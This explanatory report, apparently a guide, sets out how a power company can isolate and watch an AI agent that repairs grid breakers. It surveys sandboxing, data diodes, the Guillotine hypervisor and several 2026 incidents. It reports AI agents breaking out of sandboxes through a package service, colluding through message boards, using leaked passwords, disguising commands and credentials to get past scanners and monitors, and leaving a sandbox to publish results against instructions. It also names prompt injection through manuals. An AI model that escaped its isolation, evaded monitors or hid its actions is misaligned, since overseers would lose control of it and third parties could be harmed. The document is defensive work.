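Imports should be complete before the agent starts. An engineer lists every file with its hash, scans the files for malware and copies them onto a new drive. After the drive reaches the server, a second person checks the hashes against the list. This check catches altered or missing files, but it cannot show that every file is harmless. For example, a manual could contain hidden instructions to an AI system, an attack known as prompt injection. According to guidance reported by Help Net Security, the risk is greatest when an agent has sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way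 to communicate with the outside. Isolation removes that outside communication, but a misled agent could still wreck the copy.

Agents that write or repair software often need additional packages, which are ready-made code that programmers normally download as needed. A download also sends information out, because the agent chooses the address it requests and could put data in it. A local copy of the packages avoids this, but only if the company fills it beforehand. Some package stores fetch missing packages from the internet on request, which passes the agent's request through the boundary.

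The company may import too few files, because somebody has to review each one. If the agent then needs a missing package at 2 a.m., the operator will be under pressure to plug in a network cable. Rehearsing the repair beforehand on a harmless version of the server would show which packages to import.

Hand-carried drives should also move data in only one direction. If the same drive brings manuals in and takes results out, it can carry malware both ways. The company should use separate, labeled drives for imports and results, and never take an import drive back to an office computer.

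A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so changing the settings cannot reverse the flow. It also cannot confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to number its messages and send each more than once, and the receiving side checks the numbers for gaps.

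The diode points outwards when it is used to export logs. It prevents anyone outside from sending commands to the agent, but an agent that can write to its log can still send information out, such as a password. The receiving machine should therefore store log entries without acting on them, and the people who read them should treat any links or instructions in the text as suspect.

Results are probably the most dangerous channel in the breaker repair, because the company wants to load them into the real grid. An agent that cannot reach any live breaker could still cause a power cut if somebody later installs its faulty repair. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary by a security researcher, argues that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. The researcher's team had presented seven cases in which restricted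 coding agents escaped by interacting with trusted outside software. OpenAI applies its stronger sandboxing both to the code a model writes and to software that could be compromised while processing the model's output.

The company should therefore accept results only as plain text, which a person can read and which cannot run by itself. A reviewer can compare the repaired settings with the originals line by line, then try them on another isolated copy before anyone applies them to the grid.

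### Keeping the log and getting it out

The log that Protocol 7 requires should not be on the server the agent is repairing, because the agent has administrator rights there and could change any file.

The hash chain that AEGIS requires does not solve this, because anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, leaving the chain consistent. The company can detect the change only if it has an earlier copy of the hashes where the agent cannot reach it.

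In the power company's room, the natural place for the log is the second machine, which also runs the software that passes tool requests from the model to the server. That software can record each request before carrying it out and add the result afterwards. The agent's tools should have no account on this machine.

From there the log can leave entry by entry through a data diode, or on a write-once disc at the end of the run. Either can handle the log's size. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds for nine hours makes 3,240 calls, which at 20 kilobytes each come to about 65 megabytes. For a single run, a write-once disc is probably enough if the operator copies the latest hash into a paper notebook every hour. If anyone then altered an earlier entry, the resulting chain would not match the notebook.

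A diode is worth its price when people outside need to follow the run live, or when the company expects many runs. But because no signal can come back through it, nothing inside the room can detect that the recorder outside has stopped working. Somebody has to watch the recorder and telephone the operator if it stops, and the operator should then pause the run.

Suppose the company buys a diode. Its list of channels could look like this:

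| Channel | Direction | Purpose | Who checks it | How it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import drive | In | Brings the breaker software, the model, packages and manuals | An engineer and one approver compare the files with the approved list | The operator removes the drive and locks the USB ports before the agent starts |
| Operator's console | Both | Lets the operator watch the run and halt it | The other approver traces its cables to confirm that they stay in the room | The operator locks it when the run ends |
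| Log link (diode) | Out | Sends a copy of each log entry to a recorder next door | An auditor checks the numbering and the hashes | The operator unplugs the fibre once the auditor confirms the last entry |
| Results drive | Out | Carries the repaired settings and the agent's report as plain text | An engineer who did not set up the run reads every change | The engineer destroys the drive after the review |

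Only the console and the log link are open while the agent is working. The company uses the import drive before the run and the results drive after it.

The table has no line for checking licences, setting the clock or looking up internet addresses. Server software commonly does all three over the network automatically, and a team may permit them out of habit. An address-lookup service was the opening in OpenAI's September incident. The power company can obtain a licence that works offline, set the clock by hand and give the server a fixed list of the few addresses inside the room.

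### OpenAI's offline world

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its leading models in research clusters (large groups of linked computers) for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume, as it explained in August. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges.

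OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes the arrangement that followed. According to Huxiu, the agent's code on Linux machines runs in a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. Outside the physical server, firewalls restrict the agent's connections, and identity controls limit which cloud services it can use. These outer controls must keep working even if the agent has taken over the server. OpenAI describes the outermost layer as a perimeter that cuts the entire cluster off from the internet, and cites the July incident as its reason for not relying on sandboxing alone.

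The models still have to learn to use the web, because OpenAI sells agents that browse and operate applications. So OpenAI saved and indexed a large number of web pages inside the perimeter. Agents search this collection and open stored copies of its pages. They have a browser, tools for operating a computer and a place to run code, but nothing they do can affect a real website. They can communicate only with other agents OpenAI has authorised them to contact. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

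An agent cannot place an order on a saved copy of a shop's website. The research project WebArena therefore provides working imitations of a shop, a forum and a software-development site, which a team can run on its own machines. A test can then check whether the agent created the item it was supposed to create. The power company can use saved pages for the manuals but needs a working copy of the breaker software.

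OpenAI's cluster is not air-gapped. The company kept some outside connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks, and considers complete isolation infeasible for now, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI's own test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the services behind these permitted channels, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports, and the company has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

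In AEGIS terms, this is network isolation, with several routes that someone has to keep defending. A company with a huge cluster and research staff in many places may have no practical alternative. The power company can simply unplug a cable, because its run lasts one night, uses two machines and needs no outside service to confirm identities. That would isolate the run better than copying OpenAI's design.

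Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made narrower changes. It tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Guillotine

OpenAI's arrangement relies on ordinary processors and on hypervisors that share those processors with the agent's code. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) argues that this isolation is too weak for the most dangerous models, because a malicious model could study the hypervisor and the hardware until it found a way out. The paper proposes a new kind of hypervisor and new hardware to run it on.

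On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the virtual machine take turns on the same processor cores, the units that carry out instructions. Each can leave traces in a core that could reveal information to the other. Guillotine gives the hypervisor its own cores and memory, with no wiring that would let the model's cores read that memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, inspect and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. They also prevent the model from adding new program code while it runs, so that it cannot improve itself.

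The model cannot operate any device directly. To send data over a network, for example, it writes a request into a shared area of memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor examines the request, carries it out if it is reasonable and puts the result in the same area. Mickens and colleagues call each such permitted channel a port. The hardware forces all of the model's communication through ports, so the hypervisor can record everything that passes in or out.

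Guillotine has six isolation levels:

1. **Standard.** The model uses its ports under the normal restrictions.
2. **Probation.** The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. **Severed.** The model loses all its ports but keeps its power, so people can examine its memory.
4. **Offline.** All the cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables. Administrators can reconnect them.
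5. **Decapitation.** The switches damage the cables, and somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation.** Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware.

The power company doesn't need the last two, but the severed level is worth imitating. Cutting the power erases the server's working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong. If the server is already disconnected from everything except power, the operator can often pause the virtual machine first and preserve its memory for investigators.

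Seven administrators control the isolation level. At least five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers to favour safety and to cope with a model that has manipulated some of the administrators. Because five plus three exceeds seven, two separate groups can never have the votes to loosen and tighten isolation at the same time. A model would have to win over five administrators either to get its restrictions loosened or to stop the others from tightening them.

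The rule has a cost when people are hard to reach. Suppose each administrator is reachable half the time, independently of the others. There are 128 equally likely combinations of who is reachable and who isn't. Nobody is reachable in 1 of them, exactly one person in 7, and exactly two in 21. That leaves 99 combinations with at least three people:

99 / 128 ≈ 77%

At least five people are reachable in 29 combinations (21 with five, 7 with six and 1 with all seven):

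29 / 128 ≈ 23%

A request to loosen the isolation would therefore usually have to wait, which is tolerable. But 23% of the time, too few administrators would be available even to tighten it, which could be disastrous in an emergency. If each administrator is reachable 90% of the time, at least five are available about 97% of the time, and at least three almost always. A rota could achieve this. The calculation still assumes that each administrator's availability is independent of the others', which is false at times such as 3 a.m. on a public holiday, when all seven may be asleep.

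Guillotine's hypervisor can tighten the isolation without a vote, but it can never loosen it. If it detects certain faults in its own operation, it goes offline. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals called heartbeats, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

Requiring three votes to tighten isolation would be too much for the power company, because the operator must be able to halt the run alone and at once. Both approvers should have to agree again before anyone connects a cable or opens a new channel during the run. As in Guillotine, this makes isolation easier to tighten than to loosen, but it requires far fewer people.

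Guillotine is still a design. Mickens and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop and reported no prototype or measurements. Building it would require new processors, a hypervisor with a mathematical proof of correctness, and laws that oblige developers to use it. The paper leaves recognising misbehaviour to a separate detector, which it does not specify in detail. Without any of this, a team can already use ordinary equipment to set up physical disconnection, heartbeats, and controls that are easier to tighten than to loosen.

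### Security Level 5

People often cite Security Level 5 as the standard for isolating powerful AI systems. The term comes from a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which set out five levels of protection for AI developers after interviewing 32 experts. Level 5, the highest, is for defence against the most capable states. The report deals only with the theft, copying or imitation of model weights.

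In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from such attackers. The necessary measures, including completely isolated networks, could take five years to put in place, according to SecurityWeek. RAND also recognised a commercial obstacle, because customers expect to use these models online at any time.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) later turned the level into a list of requirements, concentrating on what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff. It adds 43 controls to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and its target date is 2028 or 2029. The planned architecture is an air-gapped network. Within it, the weights sit in smaller enclosures that run as little software as possible, all of it approved. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclosure, and larger transfers have to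 travel on encrypted drives.

That speed limit is a clever defence against theft. RAND notes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Over a link limited to one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about 93 days:

8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds

Under the speed limit, a thief would need to go unnoticed for three months. But the limit hardly restrains an agent trying to act on the outside world, because a harmful command might be only 100 bytes long and would cross the link in under a millisecond. The air gap helps against both dangers, while the speed limit helps mainly against theft.

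RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied a similar scale to the ideas behind AI models. Its top levels could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel. A developer that adopted these rules would already have its staff on site, making it easier to station an operator beside each run.

The power company, by contrast, uses a model whose weights are public, and RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a published model. Security Level 5 certification would protect the company against the theft of weights that anyone can already obtain, but would not show whether the import drive was clean or whether anyone had read the repaired settings.

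## Checking that the isolation holds

Under Protocol 7, the power company must confirm that its isolation holds before the agent takes any action. A wiring diagram is not enough, because it shows what the engineers meant to build, and the agent will be working with what they actually built.

### What counts as confirmation

The company should start by listing every link that crosses the boundary or could cross it, and recording who can open each one, when, and what lies at the other end. The list should include the four permitted channels and any unintended links, such as the network socket of the server's management computer or a phone that can share its internet connection.

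Next, a tester logs in to the server with the same rights the agent will have and tries to open an outside web page, look up an internet address, and reach the office network, the backup store and the real grid. Every attempt should fail.

A failed connection attempt is evidence of isolation only if the same attempt would have succeeded on a connected machine, since a test program with a typo fails everywhere. The tester should therefore first confirm that the program connects from an ordinary office computer. The company should also put a receiver outside the boundary and check that nothing arrives there, because a firewall sometimes blocks the reply but lets the request out, and an agent can leak a password in the request alone.

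Someone who did not build the isolation should then inspect it from outside, because a builder who missed a route in the design will probably miss it again. The inspector follows each cable to its end, checks every socket and, if there is a firewall, reads its current rules and traffic log.

These checks show the room's state at one moment, but the run lasts nine hours. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes accidental gaps to human error and to combinations of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The company should therefore forbid changes during the run and repeat the inside test automatically. If the test runs every ten minutes, a new opening could still go undetected for almost ten minutes. An alarm that goes off when someone connects a cable is faster, provided that it does not depend on the server, where the agent has administrator rights.

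### Routes that open later

An inspector counts only the links open during the visit, but the isolation's safety depends on every route that opens at any time, including a drive that someone carries in.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) provides a notation for this difference. Each machine is a point, and Eₜ is the set of links open at time t. A boundary separates the machines inside it from the rest.

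- The instantaneous cut at time t is the number of links in Eₜ that cross the boundary. An inspector who visits at time t sees these.
- The temporal cut over a period W is the number of different links that cross the boundary at any time in W. Anyone who doesn't know when each link will open has to block all of them.

In symbols, the temporal cut is:

| ⋃ {e ∈ Eₜ : e crosses the boundary} |, taken over all t in W

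The symbol ⋃ combines the links from every moment in W into one set, and the vertical bars count them. A link open at several moments counts once.

Takashita's smallest example has four machines, with 0 and 1 inside the boundary and 2 and 3 outside. The links alternate between two patterns.

| Step | Open links | Links across the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0–1 and 2–3 | 0 |
| Odd | 0–2 and 1–3 | 2 |

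The temporal cut over both steps is 2. A file on machine 0 can move to machine 1 at the even step and then to machine 3 at the odd step, even though no complete path from 0 to 3 exists at either step. An inspector who checks only at an even step sees nothing crossing the boundary and concludes that there is nothing to block.

A carried drive works in the same way. Someone plugs it into the server in the afternoon and into an office computer in the evening, though the server is never connected to the office. Takashita therefore describes an air gap as a schedule with no permanent crossing links, in which inspecting carried media replaces a firewall.

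The power company can count the crossings in its own plans. It expects three: the import drive at 4 p.m., the log link from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and the results drive at 10 a.m. Suppose an engineer also connects a laptop for ten minutes at 6 p.m. to copy a forgotten file. That raises the temporal cut from 3 to 4. An inspector who arrives at midnight sees only the log link, finds it on the inventory and passes the room.

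The chance of detecting an intermittent link rises only in proportion to the time spent watching. If a link opens for one hour of a repeating 24-hour cycle, an inspector who watches for six hours from a random starting time has a 25% chance of seeing it. If the agent can choose when to open the route, it can wait until the inspector has gone, and only continuous observation will catch it. The inventory therefore has to include every route that could open, because observation can't reliably reveal them.

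Takashita's larger results are dramatic but should be discounted somewhat. In a simulated network that Takashita designed, with 16,384 machines and rotating links, an inspector sees no links between the two halves 93% of the time, but keeping the halves apart permanently requires blocking 8,192 links. In daily records of the real internet's structure from 1997 to 2000, the links that appeared over two years were at most twice as numerous as those in a single snapshot, once Takashita had removed the effect of growth. An ordinary server room is probably more like the power company's example than the simulation, but a single forgotten laptop can still break its isolation.

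The preprint also reports a test on a real trading program in which Takashita planted eight forbidden routes. A check of every path the program's code made possible found all eight, while an older check that searched for banned words found two. Takashita chose the holes and built the winning tool, so the perfect score overstates how well the tool works, but the word list's poor result is easy to explain. In a related count on a coding agent's tools, 5 of 10 effects were still available through the command line after every named tool for them was removed. The power company's agent also has a command line, so its inventory should list effects, such as sending data or creating accounts, as well as tool names.

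Files that one run leaves for the next are another delayed route. On 19 July, agents using one OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the company's package service and used it to regain administrator rights there. The power company should start both machines from a clean copy before every run.

### Four disclosures from 2026

Several times in 2026, a model reached outside systems from an environment its developer had thought was closed. The table covers the best-documented disclosures, with details from OpenAI's technical report and from Anthropic. The September details come from Business Standard and from the OpenAI account that ETV Bharat quoted.

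| Case | Boundary assumed | What was open | How long | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Separate sandboxes with no direct internet access | A shared package service that could fetch files from outside | 11 days from the final opening to the decisive alert, and 54 days from the first one in May | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
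| Anthropic's first three cases | A simulation with no internet access | An internet connection in a partner's test environment | Roughly three months for the earliest, which dates from April | Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth case | A test environment with no internet access | An internet connection | About seven months, from January to August | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for outside investigators |
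| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | An offline training environment | A faulty address-lookup service | Business Standard gives no duration | OpenAI discovered that an agent had contacted an outside chatbot |

The July agents needed software packages for their tasks, so OpenAI let them use a package service that it hosted internally. The agents found flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face with passwords that other people had left exposed online.

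OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this well before the alert of 19 July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a cyberattack test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a stepping stone, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the overloaded service stopped working, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

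OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed the agents' shared password and blocked the weak points it knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but an agent got through about 35 hours later. Anyone checking the repair on the afternoon of 6 July could reasonably have called it sound.

OpenAI had closed the holes it had seen agents use, but the sandbox could still connect to the service, and the service to the internet, so the agents only had to find another hole. This illustrates Takashita's argument. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from that environment.

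The agents' isolation from one another failed too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research carried out the investigation. The package service did not keep its users' activity separate, so each agent could see, without breaking anything, that others were fetching packages.

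METR's numbers are approximate, and its investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. They used AI agents to read much of the material, though they say these agents are often unreliable. The team did not check OpenAI's technical report.

The two investigations also differ on how far the agents' transcripts can be trusted. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may mean different records. Either way, the power company should not use the agent's transcript as proof that the isolation held. It should compare the transcript with the records from the firewall, the cable alarm and the log recorder,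 because the agent cannot edit those records.

Anthropic's cases were simpler. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment online. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's post, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

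The review missed the fourth incident because Anthropic scanned only the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, which left out a set of runs that also had it. A review that relies on a list of connected environments will repeat any mistake in the list. Anthropic has since engaged METR for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

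### Isolation that was never there

The July agents broke through a boundary, whereas in Anthropic's three cases the boundary was believed to exist but didn't. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and when the model came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular, the partner in Anthropic's three cases. Irregular had invented a target for a hacking exercise, and the target's name happened to match that of a real website. The models had been told they were offline, but an error in the test environment had left them online, and one of them exploited the real site. OpenAI stresses that this took no sophisticated escape or unknown flaw.

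Different checks catch these two failures. A simple connection test is essential, but passing it is only weak evidence that the isolation holds. A tester who tried to open an outside web page from inside Irregular's environment would probably have found the mistake in a minute. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed the same test in July. When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, the network controls blocked it, and the agent went through the package service instead.

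The September case lies somewhere in between. OpenAI had built a boundary, but an error left a gap in it. Testing whether the sandbox could look up outside addresses might have revealed the gap, depending on what the error was.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these failures from a British case sometimes counted among them, because the AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model in that case, Claude Mythos 5, access to the live internet. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions, which inspecting cables would not have prevented.

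A false belief about isolation does more damage if the company passes it on to the agent. An agent told that every machine it can reach is a copy has less reason to hold back if it reaches the real grid. The power company should tell its agent which server it may touch and instruct it to stop and report if it finds it can reach anything else.

### OpenAI's attacks on its own isolation

Ordinary tests check for openings that somebody could have predicted. To find the others, a company has to red-team the isolation, which means letting a skilled attacker try to break it. Before OpenAI announced its offline training environment in October, it had AI agents attack the isolation, using what Business Standard describes as a vast amount of computing power.

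The weaknesses that OpenAI reported were of three kinds:

- **The virtual machines.** The agents found flaws that let them escape from the virtual machines onto the computers underneath. OpenAI fixed these flaws and disclosed them, as Engadget reports.
- **The remaining outside connections.** The flaws that the agents found in nearly all of OpenAI's permitted channels gave them limited internet access. Besides patching the software, OpenAI informed the vendors.
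- **The separation between agents.** Because separated agents could still signal to each other, OpenAI added checks to its monitoring that look for models trying to collaborate.

The flaws in the outside connections should worry anyone with a short list of permitted channels, because OpenAI had already shortened its own list after July and had good reason to protect the channels that remained.

OpenAI tested its own system with its own models and chose what to publish. Engadget and Business Standard do not report how many attempts the agents made or how long they searched, so an outsider can't tell whether the agents had found nearly all the flaws or would have found as many again in another week. Agents got around the repairs of early July within days, which is a reason for caution. A repair should be followed by another round of attacks. In November, OpenAI reported that teams of its strongest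 models now continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

OpenAI's guidelines of late September recommend having saved versions of the model in training attack every service the model could touch, including any store of saved web pages, according to The Indian Express. A weaker model might miss flaws that the model in training would find. But running an agent whose task is to break out is itself high-risk, and the guidelines call for a safety analysis before the run starts.

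The power company can't match this effort, but it could hire a security tester for a day or two. Unplugging the cable already gives it a good deal of protection, because an agent that escaped from the virtual machine would reach another computer in the same room that also has no outside connection.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to get out and all of them fail. That sounds conclusive, but it leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

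(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

100 clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts, so the tester would need about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

The attempts also have to differ from each other. A firewall that blocks a request to one address once will block it a hundred times, so the repeats add almost no evidence. For a hundred useful trials, the company would need something like a hundred full rehearsals in which an agent works on a task and might look for a way out.

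In Anthropic's review, three incidents in 141,006 runs give a rate of about 1 in 47,000. This figure seems much better, but three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the incidents were independent, the 95% range would be about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. They were hardly independent, since all three came from one misunderstanding with one partner. The calculation also omits the fourth incident because its run was not among the 141,006.

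The 1 in 47,000 figure also measures the wrong thing for the power company, which needs to know how often isolation holds. Anthropic selected runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, then counted the incidents in which it broke into a real organisation's systems. If the internet was open and the model left it alone, the run counts as a success even though its isolation had failed completely.

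Neither figure carries over to a more capable model, which may find a route that its predecessor tried and gave up on. The figures also don't carry over easily to a harder task. The test behind the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they had to work. A hundred short rehearsals with easy repairs would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it gets stuck during a nine-hour run. The company should include at least a few rehearsals with a fault that cannot be repaired.

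Instructions can also change how often agents compromise systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tendency fell to less than 1% of its original level when agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product. That is encouraging for people who use the product as sold, but it means a test under one set of instructions does not cover a run under another.

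### Grading a sandbox from 0 to 4

AEGIS Initiative treats isolation as present or absent. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by a developer who writes as georgebuilds, proposes a finer scale. It scores each of a sandbox's seven layers from 0 to 4 for strength: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, passwords, control over destructive actions, and logging. The last column of the table below applies the scale to the power company's network boundary.

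| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | The server has an ordinary connection |
| 1 | The program has to cooperate and can ignore the limit | A setting asks programs to use an approved route |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit | A firewall blocks the server, but an administrator could change the rule |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can lift it once it applies | The agent's process starts with network access permanently removed |
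| 4 | The thing to be attacked does not exist | The server has no network hardware |

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how finely each control can be set. The taxonomy's author warns against judging a sandbox by its best layer. In the author's view, the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords, gives a false sense of security. E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for passwords, because it keeps them where the agent can read them.

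No product in the taxonomy covers all seven layers well, so its author recommends combining several and taking the highest score at each layer. This rule is too generous because it assumes that the products don't interfere with each other and that no shared service provides a way around all of them.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, tries to score OpenAI's July sandbox from public statements. It gives the network boundary a 2 and the passwords a 0 or 1, and leaves several layers unscored for lack of information. It also points out that the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and that the logging score ignores how quickly an alert reaches a person. Nearly all of the published product scores are based on documentation rather than testing, and the scheme's first version is still awaiting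 community review.

A score therefore describes a design, which the actual setup may not match. A server designed without network hardware earns a 4, but the 4 is wrong if a technician has left a wireless card in it. The scale can still fix a weakness in Protocol 7, which counts a firewall and an unplugged server as equally good. The power company could keep the yes-or-no rule but require a 4 for the network boundary in the top tier. For passwords, a 4 would mean that the copy contains no password that works anywhere else.

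### A pass/fail checklist

The company should not start the run until the first nine checks pass. If the tenth fails, the operator halts the run. If the last one fails, the company treats the run as a breach until someone can explain the difference.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | It lists every route that could open between the first import and the destruction of the results drive | It lists only the links that are open today |
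| 2. Outside inspection | Someone who did not build the isolation traced every cable and found no unlisted link | The builder did the inspection, or an unlisted link turned up |
| 3. Working test program | The program got through from an ordinary office computer | Nobody tried it on a connected machine |
| 4. Test from inside | Every attempt with the agent's rights failed, and the outside receiver recorded nothing | Any attempt succeeded, or anything arrived |
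| 5. Indirect routes | The tester established what each machine within the agent's reach can itself contact | The team trusted a service because it was internal |
| 6. Leftovers | Both machines started from a clean copy | Files or accounts remain from an earlier run |
| 7. Old passwords | The real grid rejected the passwords found on the copy | Any password worked, or nobody tried them |
| 8. Strength | The network boundary scores 4, and the inspector has seen why | The score comes from documentation alone |
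| 9. Validity | Hardware, settings, tools, instructions and model are the same as in the tests | Something has changed since |
| 10. Repetition during the run | Each automatic test fails to get out, and the cable alarm stays silent | A test gets out, the alarm sounds, or either stops reporting |
| 11. Records after the run | The alarm, log recorder and drive records match the inventory and the agent's transcript | Any entry lacks an explanation |

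## What the operator must be able to see and stop

A boundary that passes every check limits how far a failure spreads, but it doesn't alert the operator to it. The power company could seal the room at 9 p.m. and not learn until it opened the door at 6 a.m. that the server was wrecked and the repair hadn't been made.

### Why a sealed room still needs a person

The two approvers cannot fill this gap, because they decide the evening before, based on what they can foresee. During a nine-hour run, the agent will probably encounter something nobody foresaw, and somebody then has to judge whether its response is within the run's scope.

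OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model instructed to post its programming benchmark results only to the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

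Somebody could have written a rule in advance to set which instructions took priority, but nobody expected them to conflict. A person following the run would have easily understood the problem and had an hour to act.

Software can also watch the agents. OpenAI monitors every internal use of its leading models that involves tools. Unlike a person, a monitoring program doesn't get bored, and it can follow far more agents. If the power company has such a program, it should use it.

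But a monitor is software that people can misconfigure as easily as a firewall, and someone still has to decide what to do about an ambiguous alert. That person may decide badly, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let the suspicious test continue. An operator is worth having only under certain conditions.

### When presence helps

To prevent harm, an operator must see the action, understand it, have the authority to stop it, and stop it before the damage is done.

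An operator who sees only individual commands may miss their purpose. In another case from OpenAI's account of its long-running model, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model had stated in its comments to the user, and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. An operator who could read those comments alongside the commands would have known what the steps were for. OpenAI now has a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and assesses what outcome they are meant to achieve. The operator needs to do the same, without relying on the agent to state its purpose.

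The operator needs to know the equipment to understand what the AI is doing. For example, changing a breaker's time delay from 0.3 to 3 seconds might be a repair or a serious mistake, and only someone who knows the equipment could tell which. The power company should therefore choose an engineer who could do at least a rough version of the repair by hand.

Unclear authority to stop the run was the problem in OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. The company attributed the delay to "confusion around whether it should have been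 stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A better screen would have made little difference, because a person was looking at the right alert almost immediately. A written instruction to stop first and discuss afterwards might have prevented most of the delay.

### The operator's screen and the page beside it

AEGIS Initiative lets the company decide what equipment the operator gets. The company needs to provide a live view of the run, a page listing the limits and a stop control. It also needs a rule for when the operator is away.

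The live view should come from the log on the second machine, not from a summary written by the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. For each request, the screen should show the command, what the command would change, the agent's stated reason and the result. A running comparison would also show how much the server's settings have changed from the originals.

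Suppose nine in ten of the night's 3,240 requests only read files. If the screen shows just a count of these and displays the other 324 in full, the operator sees one every 100 seconds on average, which a person can follow. Fixed rules on the second machine should sort the requests, because an agent that chose which of its actions were routine could hide the important ones. The operator should also be able to open the full list, since a long run of reads through password files is itself a warning.

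The limits of scope should fit on one page. The declaration made before the run is the starting point, but the operator needs it in a form that somebody can use at 3 a.m. For the breaker repair it might look like this:

| Let the run continue | Pause and look | End the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the manuals or the breaker software | The agent creates an account or changes its own rights | The agent tries to reach an address outside the room |
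| It edits a breaker setting and tests the change | It deletes more than 20 files in a minute | It tries to alter the log, the backup or the second machine |
| It restarts the breaker software | It has tried the same failed step ten times | It disguises a command |
| | It does something the operator cannot explain | The cable alarm sounds or the log recorder stops |

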